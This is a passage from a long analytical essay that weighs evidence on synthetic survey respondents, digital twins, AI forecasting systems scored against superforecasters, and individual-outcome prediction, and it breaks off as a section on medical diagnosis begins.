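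Some of the best evidence for simulation comes from experiments rather than opinion polls. Typically, researchers show some participants a text or video, called the treatment, and compare their later opinions with those of a control group. Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, simulate how Americans would respond to 476 treatments. Stanford HAI's *Social science moves in silico* reports that GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects and were as accurate as those of human experts.

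A correlation is higher when the predicted effects are in the right order, but it would be just as high if every prediction were three times too large. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, found a similar problem when they used language models to repeat a survey experiment on how accurate people think a statement is. The models reproduced the direction of several effects, but the size varied from model to model. Such predictions are good enough for choosing which of ten messages to test on people, but not for deciding whether the best one is worth the money.

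A more ambitious version is the digital twin, a model that imitates a particular person. In 2024, Park and colleagues built twins of over 1,000 people from transcripts of interviews with them. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) gives their "relative accuracy" on a standard social survey as 85%. Relative accuracy is the twin's score divided by how often people repeat their own answers when asked again, so if people are consistent 80% of the time, the twin is right 68% of the time (0.85 × 0.80). The adjustment is reasonable, because nobody could predict answers that people give almost at random, but a buyer could easily mistake 85% for the share of answers the twin gets right. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports that digital twins did not yet replicate the views of the individuals they imitated.

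### The Axios episode

On 19 March 2026, the news site Axios published an interview with Olivia Walton, who founded the maternal health centre at Heartland Forward, a policy institute in Arkansas. The article cited new findings by a firm called Aaru that most people trust their own doctors and nurses. It initially left out that Aaru had not surveyed any people. The article, *Olivia Walton* (2026), now calls Aaru "an AI simulation research firm" and ends with an editor's note about the change.

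The source document would also have misled a hurried reader. Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) reports what "Americans" think and what "respondents" have experienced. For instance, nearly 60% of respondents "report" that they or someone close to them had complications during pregnancy or childbirth. Aaru's agents have no pregnancies or relatives, so the figure can only estimate what real people would report. The document explains at the end that Aaru simulates "thousands of individuals built from real demographic and behavioral data". It also states that the approach, unlike traditional polling, is not subject to bias, respondent fatigue or interviewer effects. Simulated respondents don't get tired, but the claim about bias is wrong, as the tests below show.

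The majorities reported in the article were also very narrow. Trust in physicians stood at 52.6% and trust in nurses at 52.1%, so an overestimate of three points could account for both majorities. Tests of other synthetic samples have found much larger errors on questions that pollsters rarely ask.

Twelve days after the interview, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* (2026) repeated the estimate that 88% of Americans see maternal mortality as a serious issue. It attributed the number to Heartland Forward without mentioning the simulation. In July the same campaign released a survey of 1,001 registered voters, in which 77% agreed that maternal health in America needs to improve, according to Axios' *Poll* (2026). The questions are too different for that survey to confirm or refute Aaru's numbers.

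Leif Weatherby and Ben Recht, a computer scientist who writes about forecasting, used the episode to attack silicon sampling in the *New York Times*. Their essay, which also ran in The Straits Times as *It's called 'silicon sampling' and it's going to ruin public opinion polling* (2026), described the findings as "made up". That is fair if it means that nobody held these opinions when Aaru reported them, but not if it suggests that somebody made up numbers they liked, since a simulation can be wrong without anyone doing that.

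### Predicting an answer and collecting one

Nate Silver, the election forecaster, and many pollsters object that a synthetic sample contains no new data. A model's answers come from its training text, the profiles, the prompt and any news somebody adds, so it cannot detect a shift in opinion that has left no trace in these, whereas a survey can. FiftyPlusOne, a website that averages polls, therefore excludes synthetic ones.

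FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) adds a statistical argument. Suppose that *n* independent answers come from a source with a constant bias. Then

expected squared error = bias² + variance / *n*.

Increasing the sample size reduces sampling error but not bias. In an unbiased random sample of people, going from 500 to 5,000 respondents cuts the standard error on an evenly divided question from 2.2 points to 0.7. Morris, Leff and Enns tried the same increase with simulated people in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, and the error went from 6.8 points to 6.7. A synthetic sample's margin of error describes how much the result would vary if someone ran the software again, not how far the result is from public opinion.

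Averaging several synthetic polls does not help much. Human polls by different firms make partly different mistakes, which tend to cancel. Synthetic polls often rely on similar models, text and earlier polls, so they are likely to make similar mistakes. If pollsters used synthetic answers to adjust their surveys, and AI companies trained models on those surveys, the surveys and models would be based on each other instead of on public opinion.

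The objection is valid but incomplete, because pollsters also rely on models. They weight their samples and guess who will vote, and these adjustments can matter a lot when 3% of people respond. *Frontiers in Making up People* (Recht, 2026) draws a better distinction, between forecasting and measurement. A forecast predicts a quantity that will exist, such as the number of ballots for a candidate. A measurement has to correspond to some construct, such as the share of likely voters who would choose the candidate today, which is much vaguer. Anyone who wants only a forecast can use a model without speaking to voters, because the count will show whether it was right. Recht considers language models excellent at this sort of prediction, and cites new work by Eva Vivalt in which they forecast the results of randomised trials with surprising accuracy.

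Most opinion questions have no vote count to check a poll against. The only way to check what Americans think about maternal health is to ask a good sample of them, which a synthetic poll doesn't do. Recht also criticises conventional polling. The meaning of survey answers isn't self-evident, and when he discusses a finding that synthetic and human samples differ, he asks which is right. Another survey can't settle that question. But a survey of people at least depends causally on the opinions it is supposed to measure, so its results can change when those opinions do.

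### Tests against human answers

The Pew Research Center has compared digital twins with high-quality opinion polls. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that the twins estimated the public mood poorly and were especially prone to error for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The experiment covered both standard and topical questions, and the results varied with the AI model. This variation is a problem for anyone selling a single estimate, since public opinion does not depend on which model a researcher uses.

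*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found that synthetic respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, published in May before Smith's report, had already listed stereotyping and understated disagreement among the known problems. One mechanism can produce both. If 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support a policy, a model that gives each profile its party's most common answer will show 100% support among Democrats and 0% among Republicans. This widens the gap between the parties from 40 points to 100 and removes everyone who disagrees with their own party. If the parties are equally large, total support is still 50%, which is correct, so a test that looked only at totals would not detect either error.

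*Synthetic replacements for human survey data* (Bisbee et al., 2024) found that ChatGPT's average answers looked very similar to those of real respondents, but its answers varied less than theirs. The same prompt also gave different results over a three-month period.

#### A stable result that was wrong

Steffen Jahn and three colleagues separated reliability from validity more clearly than most researchers do. They ran the same survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, each with a new sample of people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. They also generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The study covers 123 survey variables and 11,648 observations.

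*Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) reports the share of checks for consistency between waves that synthetic survey responses passed. The share was 0.59 when the researchers asked a model for a whole batch of respondents in a single prompt, and 0.75 when they generated respondents one after another. The best procedure, which created a varied set of personas and then expanded it into a larger sample, reached 0.86, practically the same as the human samples' 0.87. But agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly every synthetic condition, and the better procedures improved it much less than they improved consistency.

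A client who ordered the study twice would have seen the results repeat and might have trusted them for that reason. The synthetic answers were far from those of Prolific's participants, the people a market researcher would otherwise have paid. Those participants are not a random sample of the public, so the experiment can't show how far the synthetic answers were from public opinion.

#### Fourteen Senate races

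Elections provide the best available ground truth, as long as the predictions are made before the vote. Verasight took 14 competitive races for the US Senate in November 2026 and drew 1,000 personas for each state. It adjusted the personas to match the 2024 result and Pew's figures on party loyalty, then obtained voting probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. It froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day. The main measure was root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared miss in the margin between the two parties, which gives large misses more weight.

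| | Synthetic respondents | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Correct winners | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| Typical error once the average lean is removed | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |

The last row follows from the first two, because the squared error is the squared lean plus the remaining variance. On this breakdown, about half the difference comes from the synthetic sample's larger lean, an error that all the races shared. The 14 races were all in one election, the two methods differed by a single winner, and the returns were still preliminary. The test is therefore decent evidence that synthetic respondents did not beat polls, but weaker evidence that they would do worse than polls again.

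Verasight sells human surveys, so it has a commercial reason to prefer this result, and it also built the synthetic method that did worse. But the method is public, and it could not have fitted its forecasts to the outcome. Aaru and other sellers could have entered a contest like this with their own systems, and Verasight's result doesn't show how they would have done. The synthetic sample also needed human surveys to get its party balance right.

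The test contradicts Pew's on the size of the divisions between groups. Verasight's synthetic respondents got the direction of most divisions right, with a correlation of 0.79 with a large voter poll, but they made the divisions too small, whereas Pew found them too large. The method of reading answers may be part of the explanation, since averaging probabilities keeps some of the uncertainty that picking one answer discards. Because the error can go either way, a user can't correct synthetic data by widening or narrowing every gap by a fixed amount. The worst errors were for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. Pollsters also struggle to reach these groups, which is often why a campaign wants a cheap substitute. Kennedy and colleagues likewise found that performance was worse for less common groups, such as Black Republicans.

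### Questions with no published answer

People commission surveys mostly because they don't know the answer. In tests by Morris and colleagues, also for Verasight, digital twins came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people wanted in Congress, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Using newer models, combining several models and adding live news did not help. An earlier series of tests had come within four points on common political questions, but Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* reports that errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest.

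Pollsters have published thousands of results on presidential approval, and many of them may be in a model's training text. A seller that validates its product on famous surveys is therefore testing it on the easiest cases. StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study* advertises "probability-panel accuracy" based on comparisons with Pew, Gallup, the census and other well-known sources. The product's average error was 3.3 points, but the same brochure gives the typical error of a probability panel as 1 to 3 points. The company's own figures therefore contradict its claim, whether or not the answers were in the training text.

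*Snake Oil or Panacea?* also reports wrong and even reversed predictions under new conditions. Schlegelmilch and Dome studied embedding-based regression rather than asking a model to play a person. In this method, researchers convert the description of an experimental task into a list of numbers and fit an equation that predicts people's behaviour from those numbers. The tasks ranged from judging how severe a disease is to consequential medical decisions. Such an equation can pick up accidental features of the descriptions that may stop correlating with the behaviour once the experiment changes.

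A random split of the answers hides this fault, just as it would with X-rays from a single hospital. Holding back a whole condition is a harder test. The lesson applies to synthetic respondents only by analogy, because a role-playing chatbot doesn't use a fitted equation of this kind. But a seller who wants to show that its system can handle new survey questions should likewise hold back whole topics.

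*Predicting human behaviour*, by Stafford, summarises a talk in which a speaker named Lee drew a more drastic conclusion, that the whole field is "snake oil". Lee argued that people want predictions about new cases, that new cases have no data, and that nobody can validate a model without data. This goes too far, because researchers can fix their predictions in advance, survey people afterwards and learn how large the errors usually are on questions of that type, as Verasight did with the Senate. But they can't be certain that the next question belongs to the type they tested, and the less familiar it is, the less they can rely on the earlier tests.

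One experiment suggests that models can do more than reproduce polls from their training data. *Beyond Averages* (2026) tested models against data from 2010 on how Korean shoppers bought instant noodles under 12 kinds of promotion. The data was unpublished, so the models could not have been trained on it. They reproduced the pattern of preferences across promotions reasonably well, but not the variation in quantities bought, especially the unusually large purchases. A manufacturer using the models could have learned which promotion shoppers would like, but would have been badly informed about how much stock to deliver.

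### Pilots and combined samples

Many defenders of synthetic respondents don't propose to abolish surveys. Companies can also reply, with some justification, that their systems are more elaborate than the ones academics test. A company can easily show whether this makes its system more accurate by publishing its predictions before a survey begins.

A more modest use is piloting a questionnaire before paying for the real sample. Sarstedt (2024), in *Using large language models to generate silicon samples*, assessed this use separately from replacing the main study. Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, would allow prototyping and forecasting under conditions that include human baselines fixed in advance and separate calibration for subgroups. Researchers can easily rewrite a question that a model flags as ambiguous, but people may still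 have trouble with questions it doesn't flag.

Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale, has drawn up rules for political parties that want to use simulated focus groups. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), he explains that a party should not use them to find out how people make sense of politics, because the simulation loses the silences and embarrassment that a moderator learns from. Whether a party should use them to test a message depends on how serious and reversible the decision is and how closely the simulated voters resemble real ones. Internal brainstorming carries almost no risk, but Novelli would rule out simulation for deciding whether to enter an alliance. He also warns that models reproduce average people much better than outliers, who can change the minds of everyone else in the group.

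Researchers can also combine the two kinds of data. Futurism's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* quotes a recommendation for "a hybrid pipeline" in which AI improves the design of a study and human samples remain the standard for data. Simply adding generated answers to a pile of human ones is a poor way to do it, because the model's bias goes straight into the total. Survey statisticians have a safer method, the difference estimator. The researcher interviews a random sample of people, has the model predict the answers of those same people and of a large set of profiles that represents the population, and calculates

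estimate = average prediction for the population + average of (real answer − prediction) in the sample.

Suppose 54% of 500 survey respondents support a proposal, while a model predicts 60% support among them and 61% in the population. The model's prediction is six points too high for the respondents, so the corrected population estimate is 61 − 6 = 55%. This cancels out the model's bias, and the researcher can tell from the respondents' answers if the model's predictions are useless.

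How much the model adds depends on *r*, the correlation between its predictions and individual people's answers. With the best weighting and a very large set of profiles, *n* interviews combined with the model's predictions give about the same precision as *n*/(1 − *r*²) interviews alone. If *r* is 0.5, 500 interviews give the precision of 667, which could save a significant amount of money. If *r* is 0.2, they give the precision of 521. A model that predicts national totals accurately but not how individuals' answers differ therefore adds little.

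*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, by Gao, Han and Liang, proposes another measure that a buyer could ask for, the "equivalent sample size". This is the amount of human data a conventional model would need to learn from to match the language model's predictive accuracy. If a product's equivalent sample size were only 40 people, the buyer might prefer to survey that many people instead.

### Where "fraud" is the right word

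The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for pollsters, rewrote its code of ethics in June 2026 to deal with these methods. The new code (AAPOR, 2026) does not count generated responses as research "participants", and it requires researchers to identify any they include in work presented as a study of public opinion. AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026) says that nobody should use words such as "poll" and "survey" for AI-generated data alone. That seems to allow a mixed sample if the publisher labels the generated part. AAPOR's list of required disclosures, *TI Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), adds that researchers must describe how they generated the responses.

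The professional code rightly focuses on whether anyone answered, which is the fact that matters most, but breaking the code is not fraud. A firm that sells interviews and secretly delivers generated answers deceives its client for gain, even if the answers turn out to be accurate. If a firm openly sells simulations, it can be badly wrong without deceiving anybody, but disclosing the method doesn't excuse accuracy figures it knows are false.

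On the public evidence, the Axios episode was not fraud. Heartland Forward disclosed the simulation in its document, Axios corrected its article, and nothing shows that Aaru misled its client about the method. The problem was the wording of a separate release, in which Heartland Forward described Aaru's work as "simulation-based polling" that involved "surveying general-population adults". AAPOR's new rules would not allow that description. The claim of freedom from bias was also overstated.

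Two other cases from 2026 come closer. In August, a polling firm admitted faking results in two prominent races and called the operation a "short-term social experiment" (Rothschild, 2026, *Synthetic everything is warping America*). In October, Wedgewood Polls confessed to fabricating survey data after FiftyPlusOne questioned it about raw files. The New York Times and other aggregators had picked up Wedgewood's numbers, and one of them had to remove 17 Wedgewood polls (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026, *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS*). The confession establishes that Wedgewood deceived people, but a charge of fraud would still need evidence that somebody gained from it. Invented answers would also be just as deceptive if no language model had been involved.

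Survey-takers can also use language models to answer in their place. Many online panels are open to anyone and pay for each completed questionnaire. Pew calculates that someone with five AI accounts, each completing 200 surveys a day for a dollar apiece, could collect $30,000 a month. The pollster and everyone who reads the results then believe that people gave the answers.

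## Forecasting events

Unlike most synthetic polls, a forecast of an event can be checked against what happens. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates in March, anyone can score the forecast in April. Bjarnason lists predicting the future among the services that both psychics and AI developers sell, but psychics' predictions are rarely definite enough to score.

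In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting checkable predictions from human experts and waiting to see whether they came true. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock found the experts did barely better than "dart-throwing chimps". Tetlock later identified a small group with real skill, whom he called superforecasters. Researchers now compare AI systems with superforecasters and with crowd forecasts, which may be the combined estimate of many people on a website or the price on a prediction market, where people bet on events.

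### How a forecasting system works

Most systems consist of a general-purpose language model and software that supplies it with news and processes its answers. Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for such systems ("bots"), has described how several of them work. The usual steps are:

1. The system searches for information. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 tournament, queries several news and research services at once and reads screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question.
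2. A language model estimates a probability. Metaculus's own bots must first write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one way in which each answer could come about. Their prompt tells them to favour the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.
3. The software repeats the estimate, often with different models, and typically takes the median. The median of 55%, 60% and 90% is 60%, so one wild answer does little harm.
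4. Many systems then adjust the result. A common method, Platt scaling, uses a formula whose constants *a* and *b* come from earlier forecasts with known outcomes:

log(*p*′ / (1 − *p*′)) = *a* × log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *b*

With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0, a forecast of 80% becomes 89% and one of 20% becomes 11%, which helps if the model's forecasts tend to be too close to 50%.

*AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses, estimates that good software around a model improves forecasts as much as about nine months of progress in the models. It also cites an experiment in which removing the search step made the error score 3.6 times worse. Much of the skill is therefore in finding and reading current information. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) gives the example of a bot that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the electoral board's PDFs. He works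 with Preseen, the company that makes the bot, and says an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score. If a forecaster gave an event probability *p*, and *y* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, the score is (*p* − *y*)². Lower is better. Here are three invented forecasts:

| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
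|---|---|---|---|
| The central bank cuts rates | 80% | happened | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| A company goes public | 30% | did not happen | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| A ceasefire collapses | 10% | happened | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 |

The average is 0.31. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25, so this forecaster did worse despite being on the right side of 50% in two of the three cases. If the forecast for the ceasefire had been 40%, the average would have been 0.16.

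The Brier score rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *p* = *q*. Simple accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, lacks this property because it treats 51% and 99% alike.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A well-calibrated forecast can still be useless. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show who is more likely to win. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others. The second forecaster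 is less well calibrated on this one election but much more informative, and has the better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099).

### The superhuman claim of September 2024

On 8 September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, announced a "superhuman AI forecasting bot" called FiveThirtyNine. Nate Silver had recently said that AI would need another 15 or 20 years to reach that level. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) described the bot as OpenAI's GPT-4o with a news search and a long prompt. They tested it on 177 Metaculus questions whose answers were already known. GPT-4o's training data officially ended in October 2023, and the search was supposed to return only articles published before a set date.

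The bot was right 87.7% of the time and the Metaculus crowd 87.0%. Phan and colleagues reasoned that crowds are mostly superhuman, so a bot that matches one is superhuman too.

The gap in accuracy amounts to about one question in 177, which is less than the reported margin of error of 1.4 percentage points. The Brier scores in *AI forecasting in 2026* are more informative. The bot's original forecasts scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd's 0.0952. After Platt scaling, the bot scored 0.0934, better than the crowd, but the crowd's forecasts did not get the same adjustment.

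Critics disputed the claim within days. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* reported that Danny Halawi, who had led an earlier study of AI forecasting, tried the bot on different questions and did not get the same result. It also warned that the bot's search might have let in later information, because the search relied on Google's unreliable dates and a simple script to tell when an article had last changed. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting and disclosed that, if the claim were true, a bot this simple would make much of the company's work obsolete. In the discussion *AI forecasting bots incoming*, one commenter offered to bet that the bot would do worse on questions about events that had not yet happened. In *Mantic Monday 9/16/24*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2024) found that the bot confused questions about Joe Biden with the more familiar question of whether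 he was too old to stay in office.

FutureSearch found similar faults in other papers. One, by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, reported that a group of language models rivalled a human crowd on 31 questions. It counted two forecasters as equivalent if their Brier scores were within 0.081 of each other. The crowd scored 0.19, and somebody who always answered 50% would have scored 0.25, which is close enough to count as equivalent under that rule.

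The Center overclaimed. At best, the test showed that the bot could match a crowd on one set of past questions. There is no sign of deception, since Phan and colleagues explained their method and listed weaknesses, such as poor forecasts about very recent events. FutureSearch estimated at the time that AI could beat experienced forecasters but was very unlikely to be close to the crowd or to the top 2% on Metaculus.

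### How the future gets into a test of the past

Researchers test systems on old questions because waiting for new ones to resolve takes months. The system then has to forecast as if the date were, say, January 2024, and any later information that reaches it is a form of data leakage. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways this can happen.

A model's training data may include events after its published cutoff date. Companies publish the date to tell users when the model's information becomes unreliable, and they don't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no knowledge of any meeting that year between Biden and Xi Jinping. When told that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, because the press was already discussing a possible visit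 in October.

Search engines can also reveal later events, even when results are restricted by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese group of atomic bomb survivors, and limited the results to January to September 2024. One result was dated 14 January but highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. Website owners often update a page without changing its date. A subtler problem is that later events affect how a search engine ranks older articles. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned pages about American politics, although hardly anyone connected the date with politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Deleting articles that mention later events would not solve this, because an authentic old article can still be a clue if it appears at the top of the results.

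The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher put the question to a model in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question already has an answer in 2025, the answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi's study had resolved early in this way, as had at least 10% in another dataset. Questions written afterwards from news reports have a related fault, because news is mostly about things that happened. For example, nobody would have thought to ask in advance whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, so the question itself suggests that one was.

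Paleka and colleagues acknowledge they have no proof that these faults inflated any published result. But small leaks matter when the margin is small. If leaks affected 3.8% of the questions in the Center's test, that would be about seven questions, and the bot led in accuracy by about one question.

### Live tests in 2026

In a live test, the forecasters answer before anyone knows the outcome. Metaculus has run six such contests between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best bots. Both teams answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question in each contest. A score of zero would be a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

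| Contest | Bot team's score | Statistically significant lead for professionals |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

In the summer contest, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. Only the best systems perform this well. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

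The other main test is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and half from data series such as share prices and counts of armed clashes. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked first, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind.

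ForecastBench now publishes an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. In October 2026 Harford reported scores of 68.8 for the best specialised systems, 68.9 for superforecasters, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special preparation. Even the best forecasters scored much closer to 50 than to 100.

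Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but it is right that the human scores date from July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone then, although they usually do better in teams, and they answered different questions from today's AI systems. ForecastBench adjusts for question difficulty, but the Institute concedes that the adjustment grows less reliable with time. The Metaculus contests also show a near tie, and they avoid both problems because a team of people answers the same questions as the bots in the same period.

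Good Judgment's other objection is that AI systems may be copying crowds. ForecastBench shows entrants the market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the prices shown to entrants. On the market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and the superforecasters had seen the prices too. Copying a price is harmless if you only want the best available number, but it doesn't help with questions that have no market.

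The Financial Times compared an AI system with the market on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the AI only matched the market and, according to its output, had relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment also says its superforecasters were certain of a rate cut in September 2025, when market prices implied a probability in the low 90s. This is a weak argument for human judgement, because a correct forecast of 92% has a Brier score of 0.006, barely worse than the perfect score of zero.

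As of December 2026, the best AI systems forecast public events about as well as the best human forecasters, and neither has a demonstrated lead. The systems forecast much better than the general public, but none has been shown to reliably beat a market price it has seen. Silver expected superhuman forecasting to take 15 or 20 years, and AI matched the best human forecasters in about two. The comparison with a psychic fails for forecasting, because the systems made definite predictions in advance and independent organisations scored them.

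### Questions that decision-makers ask

A probability for one event is often of little use in making a decision. De Neufville observes that decision-makers also need to know why an event is likely and what would change that. A minister considering a new policy needs conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if the government adopts the policy and what will happen if it doesn't. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he consulted expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. The Institute is preparing a new test.

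Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show what a decision would cause. Alexander's example is whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. Suppose that a bad economy is as likely as a good one, that the Democrats win 80% of the time in a bad economy and 40% in a good one, and that the winner has no effect on the economy. The chance of a bad economy is then 67% if the Democrats win and 25% if they lose. Both forecasts are correct, but a voter would be wrong to conclude from them that electing the Democrats harms the economy. The child-welfare hotline's records posed a similar problem.

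Nobody can rerun an election with a different winner, so the Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. Randomised trials offer a test closer to real policy, so Eva Vivalt's work on predicting trial results, which Recht cites, is encouraging, though it covers only interventions that someone could test in such a trial.

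Forecasts of rare events are hard to judge for a different reason. If events of some kind happen with probability *b*, always forecasting *b* gives an expected Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*), where lower is better. This is 0.25 for a coin toss but only 0.0475 for a 5% risk, so an average score depends mainly on the uncertain questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions of each kind. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses averages 0.125. Another, who knows nothing about the rare events beyond their 5% probability but cuts the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15, gets a better average of about 0.10. An insurer or a disaster agency might well prefer the first forecaster.

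Checking a small probability also takes many forecasts. If 100 independent events each have a 1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens. If the true risk is 2%, that chance is still 13%. Seeing none happen is thus weak evidence that the risk is 1% rather than 2%, although expected losses are twice as high at 2%. Alexander reports that a few months before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, top human and AI forecasters put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026 at 5%. One such surprise proves little, since 5% events do happen, but he adds that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

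### Predicting one person's life

Phan and colleagues said that FiveThirtyNine was not designed for personal contexts. Forecasting systems do well on public events partly because they can draw on news reports, long data series and other people's forecasts. A system predicting whether a particular tenant will fall behind with the rent may have only a short file to use.

The Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, is the best-known test of such predictions. It used a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child around 2000. The organisers gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 variables from the years up to the child's ninth birthday. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, material hardship and eviction. The organisers then scored the predictions on families whose outcomes they had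 withheld from the teams.

They measured performance with

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from predicting the average for everyone).

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome such as eviction, 0.05 means the model's Brier score was only 5% lower than if it had given every family the average risk. The best models were also only slightly better than a simple regression with four variables.

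The contest predates today's language models, which might learn more from the same families' records, especially from interviews in their own words. But the teams used many different methods, and their predictions were closer to one another than to what actually happened to the children. This suggests that better methods would not have helped much, because the data lacked the necessary information or chance played a large part. A high rank on ForecastBench doesn't show that a system can overcome either limit. A company selling predictions about tenants or pupils would have to test them on such people, against a baseline as simple as the four-variable regression. Even a good result would not settle whether anyone should use the predictions to make decisions about individuals.

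## Diagnosis and medical advice

Medicine has better ground truth than most of the uses discussed so far. A doctor, like a system that predicts whether a tenant will fall behind with the rent, judges one person from limited information. But a doctor can ask questions, examine the patient and order tests, and the course of the illness often shows later whether the diagnosis was right. Since Bjarnason compared AI's medical promises with those of psychics, researchers have tested language models on exam questions, written cases and patients in working clinics. The results have mostly been weaker in tests that were closer to real patient care.

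### What each kind of test can show

The tests form a ladder, and each rung supports a different claim.

| Kind of test | What researchers observe | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Whether the model picks the right answer | The model can recall and apply medical knowledge |
| Simulated cases | Whether the model reaches the right diagnosis in a written case | The model can work through cases of this kind |
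| User studies | What people decide about a described illness after using the model | People like these decide better with the model |
| Field trials | What clinicians do for real patients | The tool improves care in this kind of clinic |
| Patient outcomes | Whether patients recover or come to harm | Using the tool benefits patients |

Good results at one level of testing may not carry over to the next. A model capable of the right diagnosis may miss it because nobody mentions the decisive symptom, or it may give good advice that the clinician ignores. Even the right treatment may make no visible difference, because most patients in a general clinic get better anyway.

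The best models now score too well on medical exams for the results to tell them apart. King and Nori (2025), who work at Microsoft, point out in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that AI has reached near-perfect scores on the US Medical Licensing Examination. They think multiple-choice questions favour memorisation and make models look more competent than they are.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

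King and Nori therefore presented a harder test. On 30 June 2025 they announced that a Microsoft system called MAI-DxO had correctly diagnosed up to 85% of the cases, a rate "more than four times higher" than that of experienced physicians.

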